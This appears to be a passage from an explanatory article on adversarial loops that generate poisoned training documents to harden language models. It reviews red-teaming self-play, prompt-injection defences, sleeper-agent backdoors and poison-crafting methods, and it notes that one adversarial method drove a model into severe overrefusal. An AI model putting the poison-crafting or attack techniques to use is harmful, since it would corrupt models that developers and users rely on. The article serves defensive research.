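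### What the loop would cost

The loop is expensive because the generator can't receive its reward until a copy has trained on its text. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the eight copies trains for 300 steps after every 1,000 steps of the main run. That is 8 × 300 = 2,400 extra steps, so the loop adds 240% to the computation. For Olmo 3, it would add about $6.6 million to the $2.75 million cost of training. If the copies trained at the same time on separate machines, the loop would lengthen training by only about 30%, but the developer would need eight times the hardware during each test.

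Writing the poison would cost very little by comparison. With 2,000 documents in each set and 100 rounds, the generator would write 1.6 million documents for $640 to $3,200 at the prices Slocum and colleagues paid. Running the loop only during fine-tuning would save most of the computation, but the model would already have learned from any poison in its pretraining data.

PATCHER's measured overhead was lower because it simulates one attack per cycle instead of eight. Training took 2.25 hours, compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety training. Most of the extra time probably came from the defence steps, since each one calculates the loss both with and without the attack's changes. Running the attack and the defence at the same time cut the total to 1.55 hours but increased memory use from 44 to 91 gigabytes.

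Simulating attacks less often saves computation but weakens the defence. When PATCHER simulated a new attack every 200 defence steps, the later real attack succeeded on 8.8% of AdvBench requests. The rate was 11.0% with a new attack every 500 steps and 18.2% with one every 1,000. In the illustration, a round every 500 steps would double the extra computation to 480%.

A developer could also drop weak candidates early. Testing all eight sets for 50 steps and continuing with only the strongest two would take 8 × 50 + 2 × 250 = 900 steps, or 90% extra. But this could discard poison that takes effect late, as in the sudden flips that Churina and colleagues saw. PATCHER also gave little protection when its simulated attacks lasted only 50 steps.

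### Estimating a poison's effect without a full test

One hundred rounds would require 240% extra computation but give the generator only 800 rewards. In the QR-code experiment, Thrush and colleagues scored 98,304 texts before each of 200 updates to their generator. A practical loop would therefore need to score individual documents without a separate training run for each.

The simplest estimate of a document's harm applies the idea behind gradient matching to text. The more closely the document's gradient aligns with the one that would make the false answer more likely, the more harmful the document should be. This estimate needs no training run, but it approximates the effect of only one small step of plain gradient descent.

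Generators that learned from this estimate failed at the tasks Thrush and colleagues set. Part of the reason may be that the estimate ignores how Adam, the optimiser usually used to train language models, scales each parameter's change according to its recent gradients. Suppose a model has two parameters, and raising either by the same amount makes the false answer more likely to the same degree. Document A pushes only the first parameter up, with a strength of 2, and document B pushes only the second up, with a strength of 0.1. The simple estimate ranks A far above B. But if recent gradients were about 10 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second, Adam would divide the strengths by those figures, giving 0.2 for A and 1 for B.

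The method that succeeded gives every document a weight of 1, trains the second model with Adam, and then works backwards through that training run to calculate how much the final result would have changed if each document had counted slightly more. One run therefore produces a separate reward for every document. Basing the rewards on more training steps also helped. When the target was a tiny picture of the number 67, only a generator whose rewards came from all 96 training steps reproduced every pixel.

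Applying this to a large model would be harder. The team had limited computing power, so it used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for the experiments with many steps and looked only one step ahead with Llama. The mathematical guarantee also weakens as the training run gets longer. The result has to be differentiable, like the log probability of a false answer, so a judge's verdict on a long essay can't be used.

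*Optimsyn* (2026) uses a similar estimate, which takes the optimiser into account, to reward a model for writing instructions that lead to good training examples. In a poison loop, a developer could run the full test only in every tenth round and rely on estimates in the others, which would reduce the compute used for test runs from 240% to 24%. The full tests would show whether the estimates were still accurate. Asking a language model to judge the documents by reading them would take even less compute, but the models that Chen and colleagues tested predicted the effects of training data no better than chance.

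### Red-teaming against harmful prompts

Loops of this kind already work against harmful prompts, with which an attacker tries to get a bad answer from a finished model without changing its training data. An early example, *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), started with about 1,700 harmful prompts written by people and two copies of a 65-billion-parameter Llama model. One copy, the attacker, wrote new prompts, and the other, the defender, answered them. Prompts that produced unsafe answers became training data for the attacker, and safe, helpful answers became training data for the defender.

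| Share of answers that were unsafe | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| The attacker's newest prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

By the fourth round, so few attacks succeeded that the attacker had little left to learn from. The researchers suggested bringing in people or other attack methods at that point.

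In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both attacker and defender and learn from every exchange. This took 44% to 48% more time than training the defender on a fixed set of attacks. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate on one difficult set of harmful prompts fell from 74% to 37%, compared with 51% for the defender trained on fixed attacks. A stronger attack, in which another model plans a conversation over several turns, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

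Testing a defence against a fixed attacker can make it look better than it is. In *CoDeL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained agents to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. When the set of attacks was fixed, the share that succeeded fell from 40% to 4.5% within three rounds. When the attacker kept learning too, it fell more slowly, from 29% to 3% over ten rounds. But in the final tests, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against the agent trained on fixed attacks and 4.2% of the time against the agent trained with the learning attacker.

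An attacker can also learn some skills that carry over to new goals, which a poison generator would need when given a new false claim. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write attacks for goals described in plain English. Its success rate rose from 34% to 85% on goals it had trained on, but only from 21% to 29% on new ones. The team left using these attacks in defensive training to future work.

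Adversarial training that works against harmful prompts may not work against poisoned data. A harmful prompt causes harm through a single answer, which a judge can score immediately, while poisoning may depend on hundreds of documents that each look harmless. A model can also learn to refuse a harmful prompt, but it can't refuse a training document, because the optimiser updates its parameters whatever the document contains.

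Liu and colleagues prove that if self-play training reaches a balance where neither the attacker nor the defender can improve alone, the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always earns a neutral score, so the defender can never be forced to do worse. The equivalent defence against poisoned data, learning nothing from any suspicious document, isn't neutral because the model would also miss true information.

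### Knowing the truth

The loop needs a correct answer for every false claim, which is hard to guarantee if the generator chooses its own claims. The developer can instead start with a well-documented fact, such as the result of a vote, and have the generator write about a false version of it. For arithmetic and computer code, a program can check the answer. These methods leave out disputed questions and recent events, where a real attacker may have the best chance of succeeding.

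Automated judges are imperfect even when they only have to recognise harmful answers. In MART, unsafe answers fell from 31.4% to 4.8% according to an automatic judge, but from 17.2% to 8.0% according to human reviewers. A generator that learns from a flawed judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The reward for planted beliefs should therefore come mainly from questions with known answers, and people should check a sample of the documents.

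### Narrow and recognisable poison

A generator may settle on one style that earns high rewards. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, and it kept returning to ideas such as disinformation campaigns whatever the starting prompt. When they trained the defender too, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks. Updating the main model between rounds should therefore help, because documents it has learned to resist would stop earning rewards.

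Rewarding variety directly is less reliable. When Padmakumar and colleagues tried it, some of their attackers became more varied and more successful, but other training runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers. They succeeded more consistently when they gave the attacker many different examples and disguises to work from. A poison loop could likewise choose the claim, document type and supposed author at random, and leave only the writing to the generator.

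Varied documents may still share traces of the generator, and the main model could learn to recognise those traces instead of the falsehoods. The backdoored models in *Sleeper Agents* similarly learned to tell imitation triggers from the real one. *MART* also tested attacks that end in strings of odd characters. These produced the most unsafe answers in the first round but quickly stopped working, and training on them did little to protect the model against ordinary harmful prompts.

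Defences against prompt injection have a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 attacks so that the harmful instruction looked like part of a normal task and took effect a few steps later. The attacker's goals stayed the same, but success rates against three existing defences rose from 6% to 21%, from 8% to 54%, and from 15% to 33%.

To prevent this, the same generator could also write true documents in the same styles, so that the main model couldn't use style to judge whether a claim is true. The developer should then test the main model on poison written by people and by a different generator. If the protection works only against the original generator, the model has probably learned to recognise that generator's writing.

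### True but surprising facts

The loop could make a model slow to learn anything unexpected, which is also a risk with immunisation. Red-teaming can similarly lead to models that refuse too much, and adversarial training can make this problem severe. Liu and colleagues tested an earlier method that trains a model against harmful changes to its activations. The method made a Llama model very safe, but on a test of harmless requests that sound harmful, the share the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

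Their own method avoided this by starting half of the attacks from harmless requests and rewarding the attacker when the defender refused one of these requests. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also mixes harmful and harmless goals in every batch. CoDeL rewards the agent for both completing the user's task and resisting the attack. Without the task reward, the share of attacked tasks that the agent completed safely fell from 83% to 49%.

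A poison loop could include true reports of surprising events and measure how easily copies of the main model learn them. Suppose that before the defence, a fixed number of documents causes a shift of 1.5 for both true and false claims. After the defence, a shift of 0.5 for false claims and 1.4 for true ones would be a good result. If both fell to 0.5, the defence would only have made the model slower to learn.

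The model can tell false documents from true ones only if the documents contain some evidence of the difference, such as a conflict with other facts or an unreliable source. If a false report of last week's vote looks exactly like a true one, no amount of training on such examples would teach a model to tell them apart, so the developer would still have to check where the documents came from.

### Keeping the poison out of the released model

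The loop would leave a large number of persuasive falsehoods on the developer's own systems. If the 1.6 million documents in the illustration entered the main training data by mistake, the developer would poison its own model. Raza and colleagues recommend storing such documents separately. The developer should also train only the temporary copies on them as ordinary text, and delete those copies after each round. The main model should receive only the corrected versions. Before release, the developer could test the model on every false claim from the loop and compare it with a model trained without the loop.

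Keeping the poisoned data separate would be much more reliable than filtering it out afterwards. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poison that can survive defences applied to the training data. Mixing in clean data can weaken the poison, but only if the developer has enough data from a trusted source. The generator also needs protection because it would be useful to a real attacker. Thrush and colleagues warn that their own method could help people craft subtle poison.

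### Freezing one side while the other improves

Forethought proposes a slower loop between two teams of researchers, in which only one side improves at a time. The blue team, which defends the model, first sets up the best available data filters and tests for hidden behaviour, then stops changing them. The red team then looks for the most dangerous poison that gets past these defences. If it fails, it gets more abilities, such as adding large amounts of data at any point, making repeated attempts against the unchanged defences, or looking inside the model halfway through training.

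Once the red team succeeds, it stops changing its method and the blue team looks for a response. If the blue team starts to win reliably, its new defences become the standard and the red team begins again. Otherwise, the blue team can use extra measures, such as keeping its filtering methods secret or tracking the source of all training data. Each measure it needs shows AI companies which security to build before such attacks become dangerous. Forethought reports no trial of this loop.

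Freezing one side while training the other makes it clear which change caused an improvement, but a team that stops after training the defender could badly overestimate its defence. In CoDeL, the defender had almost nothing left to learn from a frozen attacker after three rounds. When the researchers froze the defender and trained the attacker instead, the attacker's success rate rose from 27% to 66%.

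The same idea can serve as a final test. *CoER* (2026), another defence against prompt injection, trains attacker and defender together, then freezes the finished defender and continues to train the attacker. Few of the attacks from this last stage succeeded. A developer using a poison generator could freeze the finished main model, train a new generator against copies of it, and count how many documents it takes to plant a false claim. If it takes 2,000 documents to plant the claim in an ordinary model and 2,200 in the protected one, the loop has added very little protection for the computation it required.
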